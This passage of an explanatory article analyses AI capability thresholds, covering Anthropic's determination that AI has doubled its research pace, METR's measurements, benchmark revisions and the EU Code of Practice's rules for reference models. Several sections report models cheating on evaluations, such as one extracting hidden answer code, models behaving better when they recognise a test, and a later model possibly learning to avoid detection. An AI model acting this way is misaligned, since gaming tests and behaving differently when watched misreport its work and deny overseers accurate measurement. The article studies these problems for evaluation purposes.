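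According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR roughly estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR considers that number very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Whether an acceleration crosses the threshold can depend on how the threshold is worded. METR estimated that the AECI had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. If AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1.72. In its system cards, Anthropic looks for a sustained "AI-attributable 2× acceleration", which could mean that AI has to produce the whole doubling. If AI's share is 80%, that would take a total acceleration of 2.25×. Under the policy as Zinner quotes it, a total of 2× is enough if AI plausibly supplies a substantial part. At the same 80% share, an estimate of 2.1×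 would therefore cross the threshold in the policy but not this reading of the one in the system cards.

The productivity gains reported by Anthropic staff are much larger, but METR treated them as very weak evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These numbers came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little thought, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

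Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good as before and no wordier, every economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and although Claude had checked the mathematics, no human besides Kwa had.

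Converting productivity into pace requires knowing how progress responds to research effort. Suppose the pace grows with the square root of effort, so quadrupling effort doubles the pace. Kwa's doubling of output would then raise the pace by a factor of about 1.4. The 12-fold figure from the polls would raise it by a factor of about 3.5, which is more than METR thought likely. Either the poll figure is too high or progress responds more weakly to effort than in this example.

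The same invented rule can separate the effect of AI from the effect of hiring. If a company increases its research staff by half and AI makes each researcher 2.67 times as productive, total effort quadruples and the pace doubles. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for about 70% of that doubling. A different exponent would give a different pace for the same staff and AI, and nobody has measured the exponent well. Anthropic is right to state in its policy that doubling productivity is not the same as doubling the pace. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement, which has a 2024 baseline, concerns the help each researcher gets, so a company could cross it long before its overall progress doubled.

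### From "less than a factor of 2" to "met"

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case. METR found that the staff survey was small and coarse, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

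The August report addressed that possibility more directly. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic now saw signs of acceleration in its models' ability to do automated research. The company put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" and said its own models were a key factor in the faster trend continuing.

Over the following three months, Anthropic went from denying a doubling to announcing one. Most of the wording from October on comes from Zinner's reading of the filings and the latest system card.

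| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|
| September 1 | System card for Mythos 5.1: no sustained doubling due to AI |
| Later in September | System card for Opus 5.5: again no sustained doubling |
| October 26 | Prospectus for its stock market listing: it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | First amendment: this has already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
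| November 9 | System card for Mythos 5.2: this model doesn't meet the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment: the company has met the threshold |

The denials had been getting weaker. According to Zvi, the Opus 5.5 card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, estimated about 1.7.

METR published its findings on November 5, between the two amendments. Its researchers had worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed about 15 key staff. They found that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* quotes METR's plainer statement that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks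 in one year as in the previous two.

METR's judgement allowed for a wider range than the statistical interval. It thought the true acceleration was around 2 but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The index covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. The baseline may also be too low, because growth from 2023 to 2025 could have been unusually slow. METR thought the estimate could instead be too low if automating more of the research sped up progress further.

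Much of the evidence came from models that nobody outside Anthropic could test. The Indian Express lists three of them, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training runs ended between July and October. METR got 1.9, compared with 1.7 in the Haiku card, because METR included new unreleased models. An outsider with every public score would therefore have underestimated the acceleration.

Outsiders also can't check METR's work properly. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response from Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy. He accepted that the redactions made checking harder, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. METR takes no payment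 for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

METR also compared the public and private versions of the August risk report and found that the public one understated the acceleration. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. That is below Anthropic's threshold of 2 by less than 2%, which a reader of the public version would hardly have guessed, and no available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2.

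METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15, the last day the August report covers. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. In November, Ajeya Cotra, also at METR, concluded from the new report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed it. Informed people disagree and the interval runs from well below 2 to well above it, so the data aren't enough to date the crossing, though they make it hard to defend the view that little had changed.

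### Why a model and a company can get different answers

On November 9 Anthropic didn't consider its newest released model to have met the threshold, and on November 10 it announced that the company as a whole had. The statements don't conflict, because the first was only about that model. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that a system card covers one new model, while a risk report covers all its models at the time. A company's pace of progress depends on every model its researchers use, including unreleased ones, and on how well they use them.

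Suppose Anthropic's newest released model makes research 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. An internal model raises that to 1.9, and the company expects its next model to raise it to 2.3. Anthropic can correctly report in the released model's system card that the model doesn't double the pace, even though the company expects a doubling, which is enough under the policy.

Anthropic's explanation in the filing fits this pattern. Anthropic based the determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In the same amendment, it removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

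Several models can also double the pace of research together, even if no single model does. If three successive models each make research 26% faster than it was with the previous one, the pace doubles (1.26³ = 2.0). A developer that checks only how much the newest model added would never find a doubling. The Opus 5 card makes this kind of comparison when it reports that Anthropic's internal measures showed no discontinuity when Opus 5 arrived. That is fair evidence that Opus 5 added little beyond Mythos 5, but it doesn't show how much Opus 5 and all earlier models have together sped up research compared with having no AI.

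The system cards had blurred this distinction by clearing each model on two grounds, one about the company and one about the model. The first was that Anthropic saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress, and the second was that the model couldn't replace Anthropic's researchers. If the company has met the threshold, Anthropic can use only the second ground in later cards, unless it explains how much of the acceleration it attributes to each model.

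#### Acting on a forecast

A good reason to let expectations count is that much of Anthropic's evidence comes from lagging indicators, as the company conceded in the filing. A test score reflects research done months earlier, and detecting a change in the trend takes more months.

If the pace doubles from 14 to 28 points a year on January 1, scores will take about three and a half months to rise 4 points above the old trend, even if that trend is known exactly. Four points is two standard errors for a single model. By the same rule, distinguishing a doubling from a 1.5-fold increase takes about seven months, and by then the company has made as much progress as it would have made in 14 months at the old pace. The delay between research and a finished model adds to these times.

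The higher threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose, five times the earlier trend for three months, would be easier to measure. It would require a gain of 17.5 points instead of 3.5, which is larger than any reasonable margin of error. But the company would have made 15 months of progress in those three months before anyone had to respond.

A forecast avoids the delay but is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from METR's report, and in the filing it didn't say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Readers know that Anthropic expects a doubling but have little basis for judging whether that is right. A company could also use a forecast the opposite way, to predict that a measured acceleration will fade.

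On November 5 McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and its position under the policy. The Mythos 5.2 card also promised more on overall trends. When Zinner looked a week later, neither Anthropic's newsroom nor its policy page had a separate announcement of the determination. A useful report would give the baseline dates, the models on each side of the breakpoint, the estimated share due to AI and the decisive forecast.

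Meeting the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans for this stage include recording critical AI development activity and using AI to search for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems inside the company. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. As of the November 10 filing, Anthropic was still evaluating what the determination implied.

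### Other ways to measure pace

The UK's AI Security Institute tracks AI progress in hacking by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they would take a human. It estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months. New models then outperformed both trends.

A doubling time of 8 months means that the tasks become 2.8 times as long each year. At 4.7 months, they become 5.9 times as long. The faster trend is 8/4.7, or 1.7 times, the earlier pace, which is close to a threshold set at twice that pace. But if 4.7 months becomes the new baseline, the ratio returns to 1.0, and the pace would not double again until the doubling time fell to 2.35 months. The institute therefore has to keep the old trend too in order to measure acceleration.

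This measure is easier to understand than the AECI, because people can picture a task that takes an expert a day. It also doesn't depend on one company's choice of models or tests. However, it can't show why progress sped up, so it could support a threshold on how fast dangerous abilities improve, but not one on acceleration caused by AI.

In March 2026 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed measuring the research process itself instead. Their measures include the share of research spending that goes to capital such as computing rather than to staff, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert human control. Spending and working time can change before a new model is finished, so they could give an earlier warning than test scores, but they are hard to interpret. A company may spend a larger share on computing because AI has taken over its researchers' work, or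 only because chips have become more expensive.

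## What happens to a threshold when the test is revised or outgrown?

A developer that writes a threshold as a test score needs the test to stay the same, but AI tests rarely do. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set, on which the same model reached 5 hours 20 minutes. If a company had promised extra safeguards at five hours, Opus 4.5 would have been below the threshold on the old tasks and above it on the new ones.

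In March, METR (2026) corrected a calculation error, and the correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A reduction of just over 6% would put Opus 4.5 back under five hours. The model's confidence intervals on both the old tasks (110 to 1,268 minutes) and the new ones (170 to 729 minutes) were wide enough to include five hours (300 minutes), so neither set of tasks could establish whether its time horizon was above or below that level.

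### What METR revised

METR's new set has 228 tasks instead of 170. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and changed 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily game the task. Only 102 tasks are the same in both sets. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR has timed people on only 5 of those and estimated the times for the rest.

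METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. With the old tasks, the move lowered the estimate for Opus 4.5 from 289 minutes to 270 and raised the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164. Much of this change is probably due to chance. METR found a statistically significant difference for only two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, and both did better on Vivaria.

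The March correction required no new runs. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. METR's program had penalised large values of β, which made the curves slightly too flat. A strong model fails few of the available tasks, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, making the estimated time horizon too high.

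The shape of the curve can also lower a model's time horizon when its results improve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though these results were better than the real ones. Without failures on easy tasks, the curve can be steeper and reach 50% at a shorter task length. The length of task that the model completes 80% of the time almost doubled, to over two hours. A model could therefore move away from a threshold on the 50% horizon by becoming more reliable on easy tasks.

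### Linking the old test to the new one

*Linking* uses shared tasks or shared models to put results from two versions of a test on one scale. In the invented example, the company doubled the number of dead ends in its test. January's agent took 10 unauthorised actions in 1,000 tasks on the old version and 20 in 1,000 on the new one. The conversion factor is therefore 2, so the 2% limit becomes 4% and the 1.5% alarm level becomes 3%.

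With so few unauthorised actions, though, the true factor could be anywhere from 0.9 to 4.3, which puts the converted limit between 1.9% and 8.5%. To know the factor to within about 10%, the company would have to run more than 60,000 tasks on each version. If the new test still contains the 100 original dead ends, the company can avoid those extra runs and keep applying the old limit of 20 unauthorised actions to these tasks, with no conversion.

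METR's published figures allow the same exercise with real models. Seven of them have a time horizon, in minutes, on both sets:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
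| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the estimates for the five newer models rose by a factor of 1.23, so a five-hour threshold on the old tasks corresponds to 368 minutes on the new ones. Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, has not crossed it. But if the average includes both versions of GPT-4, the factor drops to 0.96 and the threshold to 289 minutes, which Opus 4.5 has crossed. Fitting a straight line to all seven models, again on a logarithmic scale, gives a threshold of 460 minutes.

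The figure of 368 is the most defensible of the three. GPT-4 handles tasks of a few minutes, so its results are a poor guide to five-hour tasks, and the line is far off in that range, predicting 438 minutes for Opus 4.5. Even so, with five models, the converted threshold has a 95% range of 306 to 443 minutes. The extra uncertainty hardly matters here, because the measurement of Opus 4.5 is itself several times less certain than the conversion. With a more precise test, the conversion could easily become the larger source of error.

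Linking also requires models that are still available to run. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. It tested two others on the new tasks with the old software shortly before their developers withdrew them.

Whether the company should convert its threshold depends on why it chose five hours. If it chose five hours because a model that can do that much expert work could cause some particular harm, the number has a meaning outside the test, so the company should keep it, use the better measurement and accept that Opus 4.5 may have crossed it. If it chose five hours because that was a little above the best model at the time, the number only describes a position on the old scale and should be converted to the new one. If the policy doesn't give the reason, the company will have to decide whether to convert the threshold when it has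 already seen the new score.

The revision also changed the trend, because the new tasks lowered the scores of old models and raised those of recent ones. Since 2023, time horizons had doubled every 165 days on the old set, compared with every 131 days on the new one. Any threshold on the pace of progress, such as Anthropic's ratio of slopes, therefore also depends on the choice of tasks.

### One scale for many tests

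The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anthropic adapted to measure its own pace, extends linking to many tests at once. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single capability, and that each test has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)).

This curve is nearly the same as METR's, except that the slope belongs to the test instead of the model. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 140 scores 50%, one at 150 scores 88% and one at 160 scores 98%. Models above 160 all score close to 100%, so the test barely separates them. If the models at 150 and 160 then score 12% and 50% on a new test, that test must have a difficulty of 160 and the same slope. Later models can be placed on the old scale using only the new test, so a threshold of 165 would still be usable after the first test stopped being useful.

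The statistical model assumes that one number describes an AI model's ability. If a new AI model improves greatly at programming but not at all in biology, its index depends on how many of the tests involve programming, so a threshold for biological risk shouldn't use it. The statistical model also assumes that a perfect AI model scores 100%. If 5% of the questions on the first test have wrong answer keys, a perfect AI model scores 95%, and from that test alone the formula would assign it a capability of 155. Finally, the scale is arbitrary. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would change no prediction, so a value of 165 means nothing for safety until somebody works out what AI models at 165 can do.

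### The software around the model

Scores also depend on the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. In an extreme case in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores on the same day for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with alternative software, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. The model would cross an 80% threshold only with the alternative software.

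The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other developers' models, which is reasonable, since all of them can use the standard software. For a safety threshold, the higher figure is usually more relevant, because people who want to do harm won't restrict themselves to standard software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a similar example. In a test of speeding up low-level code, the model's best result was 190-fold with Anthropic's usual software and 427-fold with an experimental version. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speed-up represents 40 hours of expert work, so the model fell well short of that level with the usual software and well exceeded it with the experimental version.

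A developer can test each model with both the standard software and the best available software. The first shows how much the model has improved over the previous model, and the second shows how close it is to the threshold.

### What counts as a success

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

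| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

None of the rules for scoring cheating is satisfactory. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the model look less capable than it is, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success gives the model credit for exploiting a flaw in the test. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

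METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often models cheat. Under the standard rule, a new version that cheats more than its predecessor can score lower without having lost any ability. A threshold on such a test has to specify the scoring rule, and the developer should report results under the other rules too.

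### When models pass everything

In its February progress report, METR (2026) described its revised set as "now nearly saturated", meaning that the best models already passed almost everything in it. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable. A company with a 40-hour threshold could not use this test to tell whether a model had crossed it.

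Many tests of dangerous abilities are also less informative when models score high. Evaluators design them to be easier than the dangerous task itself, so a model that fails can't plausibly be dangerous, but one that passes may still be harmless. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and dangerous models pass the test 95% of the time. At first, only 10% of harmless models pass, so a failure lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 0.6%. A few years later, harmless models have improved and 90% of them pass. The developer then learns almost nothing from a pass, which raises the chance only from 10% to 10.5%.

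Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quotes Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, predicting that within a year developers would no longer be able to argue that a model is safe because it is incapable of causing harm. Lawrence Chan of METR expected them to argue instead that a model can't do harm while people watch it closely. Supporting that argument takes a different kind of test, in which evaluators assume that the model will try to cause harm and check whether the safeguards stop it. A capability threshold alone requires such a test only after someone decides that the model has crossed it.

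### From tests to surveys

Anthropic's models outgrew the tests for its earlier automated research threshold, which was the ability to do an entry-level researcher's whole job. The Opus 4.5 system card listed a staff survey alongside several automated tests. By Opus 4.6, three months later, the automated tests were nearly useless for ruling the ability out. Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 on a set of research tasks where only a score below 0.6 would have ruled it out. In another test, it made the training of a small language model 34 times faster, and the threshold was 4 times. Anthropic acknowledged that most of the automated tests no longer provided useful evidence and planned to discontinue several of them.

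Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, who judged whether Opus 4.6, with three months of improvements to its tools, was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven considered this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two believed the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the five who had said yes, some of whose other answers seemed inconsistent with that. Each of them either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and Anthropic reported the result as 0 of 16.

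Anthropic preferred a survey, arguing that measuring a model's effect on real research could be cheaper and eventually more accurate than building another fixed set of tasks. Its earlier surveys had covered only the heaviest users, whose work might be unusually easy to automate, so it broadened the sample. The new survey is more representative, but its results can't be directly compared with the old ones. The median estimate of how much Opus 4.6 raised people's productivity was 100%, lower than in earlier surveys, and Anthropic attributed the drop to the different sample.

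Critics objected to using the survey in place of a threshold. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, points out that an answer counted as a yes only if the staff member thought replacement was more likely than not. If all 16 had put the chance at 10%, they would all have answered no without ruling the ability out. He also suspects that the follow-up reminded people how important it was not to say yes. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom he quotes, considered the approach "totally against the spirit" of Anthropic's original policy.

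The first objection is the strongest, and the small sample adds to it. Even if all 16 honestly said no, up to 17% of Anthropic's technical staff might say yes, at the usual 95% confidence level. Anthropic also hadn't set in advance how many yes answers would change its decision. The follow-up is easier to defend, since people do misread questions, but a fair one would also have gone back to some of the eleven who said no. Anthropic described the case as more tenuous than for any earlier model, and thezvi agreed with the decision to release the model.

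Later system cards continued in this direction. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic now puts less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. In July, thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the autonomy tests were "fully saturated" and that he saw no sign of replacements. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 described the model as "far from substituting" for Anthropic's researchers and cited consistent findings from external testing.

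The biological threshold had a similar problem by November. Graders estimated that experts would need 15 working days to reproduce the reports that teams wrote with help from Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the higher biological threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed but asked what number would have been high enough. Anthropic should answer that question before the next result comes in, because the estimate nearly doubled between the two models.

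### Faulty questions

Some tests need revising because they were wrong from the start. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. Suppose a model had solved 20 of the original 50, or 40%. If the missing 7 had no valid answer, and new answer keys turn 3 of the model's supposed mistakes into correct solutions, it now has 23 out of 43, or 53%. A threshold of one half would be crossed without a new model. (The corrected tier was itself outgrown within three months, when GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.)

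OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems, in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests lower scores and exposure in training raises them, so no simple adjustment can correct for both. If the tests for the roughly 82 faulty problems implied by the audit rejected every correct solution, a model that had not seen the problems in training could not score above about 84%. The five models that Anthropic compared in the Opus 4.6 card were already between 76% and 81%.

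A few faulty problems can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. One of Anthropic's checkpoints for autonomy was solving more than half of 45 harder problems from SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average, just under the required 22.5. If three of the 45 had faulty tests that the model never passed, removing them would raise its score to 21.24 out of 42, or 50.6%, enough to reach the checkpoint.

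What a developer should do with its old scores depends on what changed:

| Change | Past scores | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the calculation | Recompute all of them from the stored runs | Keep it, unless it came from the faulty scores |
| Faulty questions | Remove or rescore them for every model | Same |
| New scoring rule | Rescore stored runs under both rules | State which rule applies |
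| New tasks or software | Rerun some old models near the threshold | Convert it if it describes a position on the old scale |
| Models pass nearly everything | Keep them as minimum values | Move to a harder test, linked while some models still fail the old one |

Developers often miss the chance to do the last of these. Once every current model scores 99% on the old test, its results are almost useless for placing the new one.

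Recomputing scores is also worthwhile when the old and new models would fall on opposite sides of a threshold only because one was scored on the corrected test. If the developer didn't keep the old model's runs and can no longer use that model, it should report two separate series. Joining them without a link between the two versions of the test would make a change in the test look like a change in the models.

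### When the model recognises the test

Linking can correct for a harder or easier test as long as the shift is about the same for all models near the threshold. It fails if newer models behave differently because they notice they are being tested.

Suppose two generations of a model both misbehave in 2% of tasks when they believe the situation is real and in 0.2% when they recognise a test. The older model recognises 20% of tests and the newer one 80%. Their measured rates are then 1.64% for the older model and 0.56% for the newer one, so the newer model appears almost three times as safe, though both misbehave in 2% of tasks in real use. A company that set its limit at 1% would release the newer model and hold back the older one.

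Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at recognizing tests. According to thezvi, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test less often than Opus 4.5 but was better at identifying tests when asked. His post on Opus 5 describes the same combination, with fewer mentions and slightly better recognition. Counting how often a model mentions a test is therefore a poor way to check whether two generations are comparable. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so many such mentions from Opus 4.6 that it could not reach a formal assessment in the time it had.

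Anthropic has tried to measure the effect more directly by suppressing the patterns inside Opus 4.6 that represent being tested. This modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, but had little effect on most other results. The increases suggest that ordinary tests understate how often the model would misbehave in use. Anthropic says that suspecting a test may instead be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be equally cautious with real users. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind is also less worried. He thinks models recognise tests because the setups share obvious features, which evaluators could presumably change.

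A developer comparing generations could repeat the suppression experiment on both models and report how much each score changes. If the newer model's rate rises from 0.5% to 1.5% and the older one's only from 1.6% to 1.8%, most of the apparent improvement came from recognising the test. This conclusion assumes that suppression works equally well on both models, which is hard to confirm. thezvi notes that in the original experiments, suppression reduced how often Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested but seemed to have little effect on unstated recognition.

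In its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed. If a later model showed much less of this behaviour, METR might become more concerned, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A limit on the rate of misbehaviour doesn't account for this possibility, because any lower rate counts as an improvement.

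## When can a new model rely on an older model's safety assessment?

A full safety assessment can take as long as the gap between a developer's model releases. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days, or four weeks, as a suitable minimum for most evaluations of severe risks. Anthropic published system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in the same month, September 2026. Some of the most informative tests also need outside experts or groups of volunteers, whom a company can't easily recruit for every release.

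Developers would like to assess one model thoroughly and let similar models rely on the result. The case is strongest for a model derived from another, such as a smaller, cheaper version. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, commented on the Code's third draft in *EU AI Act* and welcomed the draft's attempt to avoid repeating work on derived models.

If a developer has assessed an older model and found its risk acceptable, it can argue that a new model's risk should be acceptable too. This argument requires the new model to be no more capable, to be no more inclined to misbehave and to have safeguards that work at least as well.

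Any mistake in the older assessment carries over to the new model. If there is a 90% chance that the developer judged the older model correctly and a 90% chance that the comparison between the two models is sound, the chance that both are right is 81%, assuming the errors are independent. A quick comparison can also miss a difference that its tests don't cover.

Safeguards may also work less well on the new model even if it behaves no worse. For example, it may attempt forbidden actions as often as before, but by a route that a filter was not built to recognise. Testing the two models without the filter would show no difference between them.

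### What the EU Code allows

The Code has formal rules for such comparisons. Its text, available as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls the older model a "safe reference model" and the new one a "similarly safe or safer model". A developer has to establish this status separately for each risk, so a model may qualify for the risk of biological weapons but need a full assessment for the risk of cyberattacks.

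A reference model must meet three conditions:

- It has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has its report. A model that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 doesn't need either.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models, and for any other model if the developer has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.
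- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

The exception for older models is generous because it covers models that nobody assessed under the Code. It matters less each year, because a model from early 2025 is too weak to serve as a reference for a leading model of 2026. The exception could still be useful to the developer of a small model.

The new model must then pass a three-part comparison with the reference model. First, after looking for possible risks, the developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. Second, the new model's scores on quick but up-to-date benchmarks of both general and dangerous abilities must all be equal to or lower than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". Third, the developer must know of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could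 foreseeably raise the risk materially, and have no other reason to think the risk has risen.

If a model passes, its developer doesn't have to hire independent evaluators before release, give outside researchers free access afterwards for that risk, or publish a summary of its report. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the models exempt from outside evaluation as "already proven comparably safe". The Code requires less than proof, since the only differences that count are those the developer knows of or has reason to suspect. The developer must still justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

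METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers that draws mainly on the Code, usefully adds how the developer deploys the model to its list of differences to check. The Code's list doesn't mention deployment, although a large change in deployment could count among the "other" grounds for concern.

### How large is a negligible margin?

The Code doesn't specify a number for the margin, and the choice largely determines which models pass. Suppose a developer compares a new model with an equally capable older one on ten independent benchmarks. With no margin, the new model passes only if it scores no higher than the older one on every benchmark, which happens by chance about once in a thousand comparisons. If the developer allows it to score up to two standard errors higher on each benchmark, it passes about 79% of the time.

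On a benchmark of 200 questions, where both models get about half right, two standard errors of the difference between their scores is 10 percentage points. A new model that is truly 10 points better on one benchmark of a dangerous skill, and equal on the other nine, would still pass about two times in five. With 2,000 questions per benchmark, the allowance shrinks to about 3 points and the same model would almost never pass. A developer that applies this rule therefore has an incentive to use small tests.

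The Code partly remedies this by requiring developers to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", which has the opposite effect to the margin of error. One way to apply it is to decide how large an increase would matter, say 5 points, and accept the new model only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference stays below that. On a 200-question test, even a model with exactly the same score as the reference would fail, because the interval extends to 10 points. It would need about 770 questions to pass. Non-inferiority trials for drugs use the same method, which makes it easier to pass with a large test than with a small one.

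A further clause lets developers disregard minor increases in ability that cause no material increase in risk. This is reasonable, since writing slightly better poetry, for example, doesn't make a model more dangerous. But the developer judges its own model, usually without an outside evaluator, because the comparison exempts it from hiring one.

### Can an accepted model become the next reference?

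Suppose a developer assesses model A in full and accepts model B because it is similar to A. If B then serves as the reference for C, and C for D, small permitted differences can add up, as they did over the invented agent's eight versions. If every model must instead be similar to A itself, none can differ from A by more than the permitted amount.

A model accepted by comparison with a reference model normally can't serve as a reference itself, although no clause in Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter says so explicitly. The first condition for a reference model is that it has "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". The end of the same appendix implies that a model accepted by comparison has normally not done this, because the Code requires the developer of a model that loses its similar status to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts"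 of that process.

The stricter reading, that a model excused from outside evaluation has not completed the full process, fits the text better, because it would make little sense to speak of completing parts of a process that was already complete. It also fits the instruction to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing severe risks. A developer could still argue that the full process includes its own exemptions, so if the Code excuses B from outside evaluation, B has met every requirement and the AI Office has its report. The AI Office could remove this doubt with a one-sentence clarification.

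The question also affects what happens when a reference model turns out to be dangerous. The developer then has six months to find another reference for each model that relied on it, or complete the skipped parts of that model's assessment. If B, C and D each rely directly on A, the developer knows at once which models are affected. In a chain, it would have to trace the dependence through several reports. Six months is a long time when new models can arrive within weeks of each other, although a developer with reason to think a model's risk is unacceptable must act on that separately.

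### Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5

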